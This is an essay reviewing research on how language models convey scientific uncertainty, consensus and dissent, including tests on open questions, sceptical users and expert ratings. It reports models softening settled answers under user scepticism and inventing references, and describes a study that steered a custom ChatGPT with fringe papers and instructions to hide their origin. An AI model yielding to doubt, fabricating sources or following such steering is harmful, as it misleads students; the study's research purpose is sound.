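A generic claim such as "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" leaves open whether statins help everyone who takes them, most people, or only enough people to lower the average rate. A generic claim in a summary therefore does harm only if readers take it more broadly than the evidence allows.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. Participants rated 18 research conclusions on five-point scales for how widely each one applied and how credible it was. Depending on the survey version, each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each. The table shows how other ratings of the generics differed from laypeople's.

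| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A scientist who writes a generic may thus expect readers to infer limits that readers don't infer, and a model rates the same sentence even higher. When asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 26 of 50 runs. Only 6% of the people who made a choice picked it, and most preferred "this study suggests". DeepSeek chose the generic only twice, so the result doesn't hold for all models.

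The ratings don't show who was right. The statin claim was one of the 18, and many large trials support it, so a reader who knows those trials should rate it highly. A model's ratings also may not match the way it writes summaries.

The results for the past tense matter more for teaching tools. Across all groups, past-tense wording lowered ratings of how widely a finding applied by 0.36 points and raised credibility very slightly. But laypeople's ratings of how widely a finding applied fell much less than psychologists' did. Peters and Chin-Yee had suggested that developers make models summarize in the past tense. A tool that did so would score well on their coding, but students using it might still apply the findings too widely.

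### Which omissions change the claim?

A summary for beginners has to leave things out. Grawitch argues that the 2025 coding detects departures from an abstract's wording, not exaggeration, and that readers expect some interpretation in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generics can be warranted and can make science easier to follow, but they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get one that keeps the text's scope.

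That reply works for a request to summarize a paper, but not for most teaching. "Plants use light to make sugar" is a generic statement, and a textbook would be worse if it reported only the results of one experiment on spinach leaves. The generic is justified because a great deal of research supports it. Comparing it with a single paper can't establish that, so it is better to compare a general explanation with the whole body of evidence.

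Simplification also has benefits. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields preferred a model's simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. However, plain substitutes for terms such as "NP-hard" lost precision. Raters for *PERCS* (2025), a collection of plain-language medical summaries, were told to count a simpler word as an error only if it changes the medical meaning.

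An omission changes a paper's claim if the summary then applies to more people or conditions than the study supports, or draws a conclusion the study doesn't support.

| Change | Example | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word for a technical one | "Myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" | Yes |
| Routine method detail dropped | The name of the statistical test | Yes |
| Figure rounded | "31.4% fewer" becomes "about 30% fewer" | Yes |
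| Tense changed, limits kept | "Lowered" becomes "lowers" | Nearly |
| Population dropped | "In mice" disappears | No, unless other studies cover people |
| Comparison dropped | "Better than placebo" becomes "effective" | Often not, since an older drug may work better |
| Time limit dropped | "Over 26 weeks" disappears | No, if the condition is lifelong |
| Association becomes cause | "Had lower risk" becomes "lowers risk" | No |
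| Result becomes advice | "Reduced symptoms" becomes "patients should take it" | No |

Peters and Chin-Yee's examples include both minor and substantial losses. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a sentence about weight-loss surgery and cancer, but kept the patients (adults with obesity) and the comparison with non-surgical care, so a student would lose almost nothing. LLaMA 3.3 reduced a 26-week trial comparing dulaglutide with placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes to a statement that the drug is "effective and safe" for them, which left out both the comparison and the time limit.

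The coding can also miss the worst part of a change. One study found that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, those with more healthy factors were less likely to develop type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the summary also turned an association into a cause, and their scheme has no category for that.

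### When the source exaggerates

Abstracts can themselves overstate a study's findings. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had an OpenAI model rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result. In the six journals outside the humanities and social sciences, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where authors usually explain a study's limitations. No person checked the ratings. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, found overstatement in machine-learning papers and built a tool to score it, using more than 10,000 claims paired with evidence from the same papers.

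The abstracts that summaries are compared with may also be changing. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into use, which is consistent with models removing hedges when they help authors write. A summary that matches the scope of an overstated abstract passes Peters and Chin-Yee's test but still overstates what the study found.

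## Tests on disputed and settled questions

A model's explanation can omit a real scientific dispute or, through false balance, present settled science as disputed. Researchers test for the first error by asking questions that nobody has answered yet and counting how often the model answers anyway. They test for the second by asking about settled science, often in the words of a user who doubts it, and looking for signs that the model weakens or abandons the accepted answer. A good test needs both kinds of question, because a model that always reports disagreement would pass the first half and one that always answers firmly would pass the second.

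### Open and closed questions in one test

In *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?*, Bajpai, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) built SCiPS-QA, an early test that mixes both kinds of question. Of its 742 difficult yes/no questions, 510 are closed, meaning science has an answer, and 232 are open. The model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "I do not know", and only the last is correct for an open question. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the closed questions from Wikipedia summaries, and the team checked them by hand. Most of the open questions came from Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems.

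| Model | Closed questions correct | Open questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 74.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 78.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 34.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 61.6% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 28.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo answered yes or no to more than half of the questions that scientists can't yet answer, even though two of the four worked examples in its prompt had the answer "I do not know". Llama 3 did much worse on open questions after instruction tuning (its training as a chatbot), which fits the calibration results for such training.

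The bottom row shows a problem with the answer format. The small Llama 2 model did worse than a coin toss on closed questions and nearly as well as GPT-4 Turbo on open ones, probably because it often chose "I do not know" whatever the question. That answer can mean that the model doesn't know or that nobody does, and SCiPS-QA gives credit for both. One of the prompt's own examples avoids the problem by asking whether the exact value of the neutron's mean lifetime is known, to which the right answer is "No".

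The accuracy figures for closed questions also don't distinguish between choosing the wrong side and choosing "I do not know". The test therefore measures how often models treat open questions as settled, but not how often they treat settled questions as open. Open questions aren't always disputed, and 143 of the 232 in the test are in mathematics, where researchers don't usually take opposing sides on an unproven conjecture.

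Bajpai and colleagues also had eight graduates, two per subject, rate how convincing GPT-4 Turbo's explanations were. Correct explanations scored higher, but a considerable share of the incorrect ones got more than 3 out of 5. All of these models are now outdated, so the study's design is more useful today than its scores.

### What a sceptical user changes

A model that can identify a question as settled might still give way to a user who doubts the answer. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on three small open models (7 or 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The questions covered climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some asked about an established fact, and others presented a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon kept each question the same while varying the user's attitude between neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical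 and strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 responses.

A model that judged the responses on a scale of 0 to 3 found almost no false balance at any level of scepticism. Cheon therefore relied mainly on a finer measure, the rate of phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or set two sides against each other. On climate, the three models responded to strong scepticism in three different ways:

- Llama asserted the consensus about three times as often (the rate rose from 0.066 to 0.185), which Cheon calls "reactive assertion".
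- Qwen's rate rose by 0.054 while its tone softened ("surface hedging").
- Mistral's hardly changed, rising by 0.002 ("non-response").

A change in phrase counts could reflect a change of style rather than position, so Cheon had an independent judge compare pairs of Llama's answers, one to a neutral user and one to a sceptical user. The judge found the answer to the sceptic firmer in 63.6% of pairs, a real but modest effect given that 50% would mean no difference. Users who expressed concern instead of doubt had almost no effect on any model's answers.

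Vaccines were the exception. When a sceptical user repeated a vaccine myth, Llama's rate of consensus phrases fell by 0.050, but it rose by 0.133 for climate myths. Qwen showed no such reversal. Cheon regards this as the most consequential result because mistakes about vaccines can lead to deaths. But a strong rebuttal may contain few consensus phrases, for example if it cites a large study of autism rates instead. Someone would have to read Llama's rebuttals, or at least score them with a more discerning measure, to establish that they got worse.

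The conclusion that models don't become less firm when users are sceptical also fits single messages better than conversations. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate, Qwen's firmness fell by 0.22. Llama's average barely moved because its corrections of myths became firmer by 0.50 while its statements of fact weakened by 0.38. On some facts, it went from the firmest rating to the weakest. Mistral, whose firmness had not changed after a single sceptical message, became firmer by 0.17. Cheon acknowledges that these figures come from a modest number of questions. Tutoring usually takes more than one message, so the five-turn test is the one that developers of teaching tools would want to repeat on a larger scale.

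Cheon argues that Mistral held steady in the short test only because it failed to register the user's doubt. The evidence is that a linear classifier trained on the models' hidden states distinguished neutral from strongly sceptical prompts perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but with only 72% accuracy in Mistral. The margins of error imply that each test used about 50 examples, which is few for a classifier with thousands of inputs, so the weak result for Mistral may mean only that the classifier missed the signal. Cheon also tried to show cause and effect by replacing some of Llama's internal activity during a sceptical prompt, but the result wasn't statistically conclusive. Cheon is still right to warn that a model can pass a test of firmness without having any policy of being firm.

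### One claim, several verdicts

Cheon downloaded fixed models, but students use products whose makers can change the instructions or the underlying model at any time. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, put one pseudo-scientific statement to Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini models four times between October 2025 and February 2026. The statement starts from accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives, extends them to whole ethnic groups, and concludes that migration damages a group's genetic continuity. Evolutionary biologists reject that extension because ethnic groups aren't families in any biologically meaningful sense.

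The models had to rate the statement's reliability from 0 to 100 without comment. They also rated a basic description of natural selection and the discredited claim that children inherit their parents' muscles. Every model got these two right, with average scores of 95 to 100 for the first and 0 to 5 for the second. They disagreed widely on the pseudo-scientific statement. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it about 75, while most models from other companies gave it between 15 and 40.

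The score also depended on whether the team used the model through the API (the connection that programmers use) or through the ordinary website. The table compares the average scores for each in February 2026.

| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |

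Grok's average of 5.5 comes from thirteen runs that returned only a 0 and two that returned 40 and 42, so it doesn't reflect a reasoned low rating. Scores from Grok's website had changed once before. They ranged from 10 to 92 in late October 2025 and from 70 to 75 about two weeks later, with no announced change of version. Scarso and colleagues attribute this earlier change to an undocumented update, which is likely but unconfirmed.

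Two models sometimes refused to give a number. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs on the website but returned 25 every time through the API. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 API runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. Their successors never refused. Scarso and colleagues call refusal the most defensible response, since any number puts the statement on the same scale as real science. That's reasonable when the prompt forbids explanation, but a student would learn more from an answer that separated the sound premise from the false conclusion, which a single number can't do. A score of 40 might be the result of a model averaging the two.

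The study used one statement, and none of its models is current. Its main lesson is that API results, which almost all studies in this field rely on, may not hold for the website with the same name, or for the same website a month later. A school that relies on a published test would need to repeat at least part of it on the product its students use.

### A chatbot built on fringe papers

People other than a model's maker can also change its answers. For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) made two custom versions of ChatGPT that favour fringe physics, using only the standard web interface and the GPT-5.1 model. Two physics professors on the team picked ten papers for each version from viXra, a website that hosts work outside the mainstream. The team uploaded the papers and told the chatbot to treat them as authoritative, not to compare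 them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the rest of the work took a few more hours.

The custom chatbots were wrong about both a settled topic and an open one. The settled topic was gravitational waves, which physicists have detected many times. One chatbot's answer was that they aren't ripples in spacetime. The open topic was the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure it but can't derive it from anything more fundamental, yet the other chatbot's answer was that theorists have already derived it.

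The two professors marked the full answers out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.5 from one and 8.3 from the other, while the fringe version averaged 1.4 and 1.3. Most of the fringe version's marks on the fine-structure constant were zeros. The professors had chosen the fringe papers and written the questions, so they almost certainly recognised which answers drew on those papers, but the gap in marks is too wide for that to explain it.

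The study didn't test non-experts. Collins and colleagues say only that the team's non-physicists couldn't have told the difference without help, and that there is no reason to think the public could. They may be right, but a reader could notice a problem in one of the answers without knowing any physics. When asked whether a deeper law explains the constant, the chatbot listed ten explanations, including sphere packing, knots in spacetime, the golden ratio and the mathematics of chaos. It then presented these incompatible claims as a consensus, concluding that the literature "consistently" derives the constant from deeper laws. Ten unrelated derivations of one number look more like a sign that nobody has found the right one.

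This demonstration shows what someone could do on purpose, but it provides little evidence about what ordinary chatbots do. ChatGPT without the uploads agreed with the physicists. But schools build tutors in the same way, by uploading documents and telling the model to rely on them, so the quality of a tutor's answers depends on its documents.

### Mapping a live debate

A model that explains an open question needs to know who holds which view and how much support each has. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried to work this out for superconductivity by having a model read the literature:

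1. They found 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 papers.
2. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and physicists refined the groups into nine proposed mechanisms.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, guided by about 25 examples that experts had labelled, scored how strongly each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive).
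4. The team linked the scores to the material each paper studied, its methods, and the papers it cited.

About 5,400 papers supported at least one mechanism, with an average of 1.79 each. The most common were antiferromagnetic fluctuations (a kind of magnetic fluctuation), vibrations of the crystal, and strong repulsion between electrons, which are probably the three a physicist would name first. Support also differed by material in sensible ways. Vibrations dominated in the early decades, but support split among several mechanisms after the copper-oxide discoveries of 1986.

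To test whether the scores were stable, Cheng and colleagues reworded the prompts and abstracts, varied the randomness of the output, and tried other OpenAI models. The overall distribution and the ranking of mechanisms changed little, though switching models had the largest effect. They conclude that the method extracts reliable knowledge.

That claim is stronger than the check can support. The check used 50 papers drawn at random from the full set, and only about 30% of the full set supports any mechanism. At that rate, about 15 of the 50 papers would have had non-zero scores, with about 27 such scores in total, or three per mechanism. Much of the stability must therefore come from zeros that stayed zero. This shows that the models rarely report support where there is none, but it provides little evidence of how well they rank nine rival mechanisms. Models from a single company could also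 share the same misreading.

A harder problem is how to turn scores into a picture of the debate. A count of papers gives a classic from 1988 the same weight as one from last year, so the team also tried a weighted version:

$$O_i^* = Z\,O_i\,C_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} e^{-\alpha(T-t_j)}$$

$O_i$ is paper $i$'s original score, $C_i$ is its number of citations, $N_i$ is the number of techniques it uses, $t_j$ is the year in which technique $j$ appeared, $T$ is 2026, and $Z$ is a scaling constant. With the team's choice of $\alpha = 0.05$, a technique loses half its weight every 14 years. If two papers have the same original score and number of citations, but one uses a technique from 2006 and the other a technique from 1966, the first counts about seven times as much as the second.

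In the copper oxides, the weighting raised support for a mechanism based on waves of electric charge. For chemical elements such as lead and mercury, it moved support away from crystal vibrations towards other mechanisms, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as "emerging reinterpretations". It is more likely that the formula created a dispute, since vibrations are the textbook explanation for superconductivity in these metals and few physicists question it. A tutor that used the weighted map would risk false balance on one of the field's settled points.

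Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't fully separate what a paper found from how its authors interpret it, or tell whether one paper cites another to support it or to dispute it. They present it as a way to organise the literature, which seems right. For a student, a list of the main theories and the materials each one covers would be much better than a single confident answer, and the method can supply that list without an exact share for each camp.

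### Do models give the right spread of opinion?

The direct test would be to survey experts and compare their views with a model's account of them. If 50% of specialists favour one theory, 30% a second and 20% a third, but the model's account implies 80%, 15% and 5%, the account overstates support for the first theory by 30 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a dispute in natural science. The nearest studies come from other fields, and most find that models show too little disagreement.

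*CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model play individual finance chiefs in a long-running survey of business optimism. Over 93 quarters, the simulated panel's average was close to the real one (58.6 against 60.8), but its members disagreed roughly 25% less. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) repeated surveys of computer-security staff with simulated experts. The simulated answers matched the real ones weakly in every survey year, varied less, and clustered towards the middle. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), which covers public debates in the *New York Times*, 65.3% of human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. People had also made most of the models' arguments, but the models left out most of the positions people took.

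A model that plays a hundred experts poorly might still accurately describe how a hundred experts divide. Even so, the models dropped the less common views, which is a reason to doubt that a tutor's list of "the main views" is complete.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it compared models' answers with those of three human annotators and sorted the questions by how far the three agreed. For most models, the most common mismatch was a model answering "hard to say" when an annotator had picked a side. This isn't necessarily excessive caution, because if the annotators had split two to one, "hard to say" may describe the split better than any single annotator's answer. Whether the model is wrong depends on whether the question was about the law or about what people think of it.

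Even an accurate count of expert opinions doesn't show what the experts disagree about. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) surveyed climate experts and educated non-experts, and found that the experts were slightly more likely to say that disagreement in the field is about policy rather than science. An answer that mentions "disagreement among climate scientists" without saying what they disagree about can lead readers to assume the wrong subject.

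### When an open question closes

All these tests need an answer key, which can go out of date. A 2024 list of unsolved problems would normally include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years, but its status changed twice in two days in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Accurate answer to "Has anyone proved the Riemann hypothesis?" |
|---|---|
| 12 August | No |
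| 20 November | A mathematician has just released a proof, and no outsider has checked it yet |
| From 21 November | Yes |

In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported progress by Claude on a related problem and correctly described the Riemann hypothesis as unproved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) correctly described the proof as unverified. The proof is a 17-million-line program in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the program within a day, two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers accepted it.

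A model trained before November 2026 will call the hypothesis open unless it searches the web. None of the confidence measures would reveal the error, because the model would give a high probability and its repeated answers would agree. A test like SCiPS-QA with an old answer key would count "I do not know" as correct and would count "Yes" as wrong, even from a model with newer information.

Search helps, but a model that searches for the hypothesis together with AI may find Howlett's headline first. The article was accurate when it appeared, so a model will repeat it if it checks only whether a source is reputable and doesn't also compare dates. Access to newer sources isn't always enough. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025) found that AI systems cited early evidence about how electrons pair in one group of copper oxides without mentioning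 later work that had revised it. The researchers had given two of the systems a database that included the later papers.

Models could prevent much of the harm by attaching a date to any claim that a problem is unsolved, such as "this was open as of early 2026". The same caveat on every statement would be useless, but unsolved problems are a special case because people prove open conjectures far more often than they discover that an accepted proof has failed. Shifts of opinion among scientists are slower and harder to date. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) notes that models mostly reflect the views in their training text, so they are likely to lag behind in a field where opinion is changing.

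### How much room should dissent get?

Some people think an explainer should defer to the scientific consensus, and others think it should deliberately present minority views. The best argument for deference is that the reader has no better evidence. Collins and colleagues point out that even scientists can't test everything their work depends on. They rely on reputation outside their narrow specialty and know which papers to ignore within it. A student lacks both kinds of knowledge, so a fringe paper and a sound one look much alike. A model can't simply apply a definition of pseudo-science either, because philosophers haven't agreed on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), there is far more agreement about particular cases than about general criteria. That favours using the experts' verdict on the specific claim.

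The best argument on the other side goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill held that a rejected opinion may be true, and that people who never hear the case against a true opinion hold it as a prejudice. Both points apply to science teaching. Medicine has reversed hundreds of practices that once had strong support, and a student who knows only that experts accept evolution can't answer the first objection they hear. *On Liberty* also inspired *MillStone* (2025), which tests how far arguments in the prompt shift nine leading models' positions on controversial issues.

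The reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because a list of failures doesn't show how often the consensus fails. For someone who can't judge the studies, accepting the consensus may still be the best choice on nearly every question. Mill's second point still holds, but it requires less than equal time for each side. An explainer can state the consensus, describe the strongest objection, and give the reason most researchers reject it. This avoids false balance because the reader learns how much support each side has.

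Specialists also take some minority views more seriously than others. Some physicists think crystal vibrations matter more in the copper oxides than most of their colleagues do. They publish evidence and their opponents answer it, so an account of the debate that omits them is incomplete. Formulas that derive the fine-structure constant from the golden ratio don't get this kind of attention from physicists, and a student needs to hear about them only after coming across one. A model has to identify which dissenters specialists take seriously. Some systems, such as CLUE, which explains conflicts between sources, can show where two texts disagree, but they need another way to determine whether the disagreement extends to the field.

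## Expert rating of explanations

Researchers ask subject experts to judge a model's whole answer because they can use a test on disputed questions to check whether the model calls a question open, but not whether its explanation is good. An expert can notice without an answer key that an explanation of high-temperature superconductivity leaves out a leading theory, gives too much space to a fringe one, or hedges the wrong sentence. But a rating is an opinion, so its value depends on who the raters are, what they were asked, and whether they agree with each other.

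Experts seem to want models to admit uncertainty. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists tested systems that answer questions about research, and most preferred a system that acknowledged its limits to one that attempted an unreliable answer.

### Rating climate answers on eight criteria

Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, set out the design that later climate work has built on. In autumn 2023, they had seven models, all now outdated, answer 300 questions in a short paragraph each. A third of the questions were popular Google searches, a third were climate myths reworded as questions, and GPT-4 wrote the rest from Wikipedia articles.

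Three raters from a pool of 32 judged each answer. All 32 had at least an undergraduate degree in a field related to climate and had taken a tutorial and passed a test, but they were not leading climate scientists. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria of presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and four of content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and uncertainty). For uncertainty, they rated how far they agreed that "the answer appropriately conveys the uncertainty involved".

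GPT-4 scored 4.34 on clarity, 3.67 on accuracy and 2.21 on uncertainty. ChatGPT scored highest on clarity (4.56) and lowest on uncertainty (2.05). Falcon 180B scored highest on uncertainty, but its 2.55 was still below the neutral midpoint of 3.

Raters who gave a low score had to choose a reason. In 77% of the ratings of GPT-4, they chose "degree of (un)certainty not given when it should be". They chose missing consensus in 10% and missing contrary evidence in 4%.

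The 77% is hard to interpret because a third of the questions were myths, and the right answer to many of those is a firm "no". GPT-4's answers may have left out how sure scientists are, or the raters may have marked down answers that were right to be firm. Each rater had to decide what "appropriately" meant, and the score doesn't separate these two possibilities.

The ratings measure something that checking answers against sources does not. Bulian and colleagues also asked raters whether Wikipedia passages supported the main points of GPT-4's answers. The correlation between this support and the uncertainty ratings was 0.002.

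### What moves the score

In November 2023 the team tested whether GPT-4 would do better if the prompt described the criteria. In the new prompt, they asked it to convey, among other things, "the range of scientific perspectives or the limitations of current knowledge".

| Criterion | Basic prompt | Prompt describing the criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.33 | 4.10 | −0.23 |
| Clarity | 4.34 | 4.24 | −0.10 |
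| Correct language | 4.43 | 4.29 | −0.14 |
| Tone | 3.34 | 3.59 | +0.25 |
| Accuracy | 3.77 | 3.92 | +0.15 |
| Specificity | 3.29 | 3.46 | +0.17 |
| Completeness | 2.72 | 2.97 | +0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 2.73 | 2.92 | +0.19 |

Every content score rose, while three of the four presentation scores fell. Bulian and colleagues see this as evidence of a trade-off between content and presentation. The length limit may explain part of it, since adding a qualification to a four-sentence answer means cutting something else or making a sentence longer.

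The better prompt raised the uncertainty score by 0.19, but GPT-4's score with the basic prompt had already risen by 0.52, from 2.21 to 2.73, since the main experiment a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-4 in between, which apparently caused the larger rise. The team warns against comparing the two runs because the version changed and they used GPT-4 both to answer the questions and to help the raters.

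GPT-4 wrote a short critique of each answer for each criterion to help the raters, quoting Wikipedia where it could. These critiques strongly affected how people rated the same set of GPT-4 answers.

| Raters | Clarity | Accuracy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had never seen critiques | 4.57 | 4.49 | 3.38 |
| Had seen critiques in earlier studies only | 4.63 | 3.86 | 2.78 |
| Saw critiques of these answers | 4.34 | 3.67 | 2.21 |

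The average rating for uncertainty was on the favourable side of neutral when raters didn't see critiques, and clearly unfavourable when they did. GPT-4 scored higher for presentation than for its handling of uncertainty in every row, but the gap nearly doubled, from 1.19 to 2.13 points, when raters saw the critiques.

Bulian and colleagues argue that critiques written by GPT-4 help raters find real faults. They wrote 30 answers with one planted fault each, and a majority of the three raters spotted 60% of the faults without critiques and 77% with them. But because every answer had a fault, the test couldn't measure how often critiques persuade people of faults that aren't there. The instructions may have encouraged unfounded critiques, because GPT-4 had to express disagreement with a favourable statement about the answer unless it fully agreed.

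One example suggests that this happened. When asked how extra carbon dioxide affects the minerals in crops, GPT-4 answered that the gas can make plants grow more but leave them with less iron and zinc. According to the critique, the answer ignored uncertainty about benefits such as higher yields and newly thawed farmland. The question wasn't about those benefits, yet the answer's average rating for uncertainty was 1.6.

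### What newer models get right and wrong

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, again used climate questions but tested much better models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from users of a climate chatbot. Climate scientists sorted them into those that authoritative sources can answer, those that need technical skill, and those under active debate (29%). The models could write up to 500 words per answer and had to cite evidence.

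The team judged that the best models often showed the understanding of someone with a PhD. The models' answers beat those that human experts had put together with help from a weaker model. But the models had no web search in this test, and they made up between 10% and 25% of their references. An invented reference is a particular problem for a student when it's the reason given for doubt, as in "two recent trials found no effect".

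The main results include scores for citations, images, knowledge and presentation, but not for uncertainty, so they don't show whether newer models still have the weakness that raters found in 2023.

### Health answers against summaries and guidelines

Raters can also compare an AI's answer with one written by a professional. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026) did this with 45 medical questions about treatments, causes and likely outcomes. Information scientists at a university hospital searched the research and wrote a summary of the evidence for each question. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok-3 answered the same questions in early 2025, giving 225 answers. Pairs of information scientists then compared the main points of these answers with those of the summaries.

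| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Same points in both | 47 (20.9%) |
| Shared points agree, but one or both have extra points | 151 (67.1%) |
| Conflict on one shared point | 26 (11.6%) |
| No agreement | 1 (0.4%) |

In 88% of answers, the chatbots' main points did not conflict with the human summary, so the headline figure of 20.9% in "total alignment" makes them look worse than they were. The information scientists more often included extra points, but they also wrote 1,668 words on average, while each chatbot averaged between 286 and 497.

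Blasingame and colleagues caution that alignment with the human summaries doesn't establish accuracy, since no clinician had checked those summaries. The raters also knew which answers came from chatbots, and one rater in each pair had written the human summary being compared. The ratings are also a limited measure of how chatbots express uncertainty, because answers counted as aligned if they gave the same idea in different words. A chatbot that changed "may reduce" to "reduces" could probably still have been rated as aligned.

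Only one answer had no agreement with the information scientist's. It was ChatGPT's answer on whether early signs on a brain scan predict recovery from a stroke, which took the opposite view and cited a source for it. Other chatbots had mentioned that view as one of several, so ChatGPT and the information scientist may each have given one side of an unresolved disagreement, which comparing their two answers can't reveal.

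Guidelines for health information give raters more definite criteria. Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI*, used such guidelines to score answers about mammography for breast cancer and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Under the guidelines, good information on screening gives the benefits and harms in numbers, says which group of people the numbers describe, reports the quality of the evidence, and explains what a positive result means. An answer got full marks on the last point only if it gave the probability that someone with a positive result has cancer.

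In the first of two studies, the researchers sent 2,160 prompts to three models from 2024. Prompts that used the right technical terms got much better answers than vague ones. ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half of the maximum even with the best-informed prompts, while Mistral's Le Chat did somewhat better.

In the second study, 300 laypeople asked the same models about either kind of screening. Their prompts had a median length of seven words. Without help, they got answers that scored about 17% of the maximum on one scoring scheme and 13% on the other. Some participants first read a tip to ask about their options, the advantages and risks of each, and how likely these were. This improved the answers moderately, but they still fell well short of the guidelines.

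The very low figures partly reflect the scoring. One scheme was designed for brochures and websites, and it gives points for things like named authors, a date of last update and suitable graphics. In the other, 18 of the 27 points depended on details of a specific test, but participants had only been told to find out about screening in general. Rebitschek and colleagues reply that real users ask broad questions too. That's fair, and a good teacher would give the main numbers without being asked. But the models are old, so the study doesn't show how current ones would answer.

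### How far do experts agree?

The raters in the screening study often disagreed. In the first study, their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.41 on one scheme and 0.38 on the other. The researchers called this too low and had a third person settle the disputed scores.

Agreement among Bulian and colleagues' raters was medium and varied by model. On uncertainty, the raters agreed most about ChatGPT, which did worst, and least about Falcon, which did best. If raters agree most easily about answers that plainly fail, they may agree less as models improve. The team concluded that three raters are enough to compare models but not to grade a single answer.

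The largest dataset on the question comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Physicians decided whether a chatbot's response met a written criterion, such as asking for a missing detail. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no decisions by 186 physicians. Physicians who judged the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of decisions were "yes", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts their kappa at a little under 0.4.

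Few of the disagreements came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in decisions, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. That last figure overstates the disagreement because roughly a quarter of it, estimated from how often physicians disagreed, comes from responses that everyone agreed were good or bad. In a separate analysis of whether physicians disagreed, the choice of criterion explained between 4% and 7% of the variation. Replacing the strictest raters or rewriting the criteria would therefore probably do little to reduce disagreement.

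Another group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. A question may lack information needed to answer it, as when a parent asks about a medicine dose without giving the child's weight, or it may be complete but have no clear answer in medicine.

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases where physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
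| Missing information or unclear wording | 28.0% |

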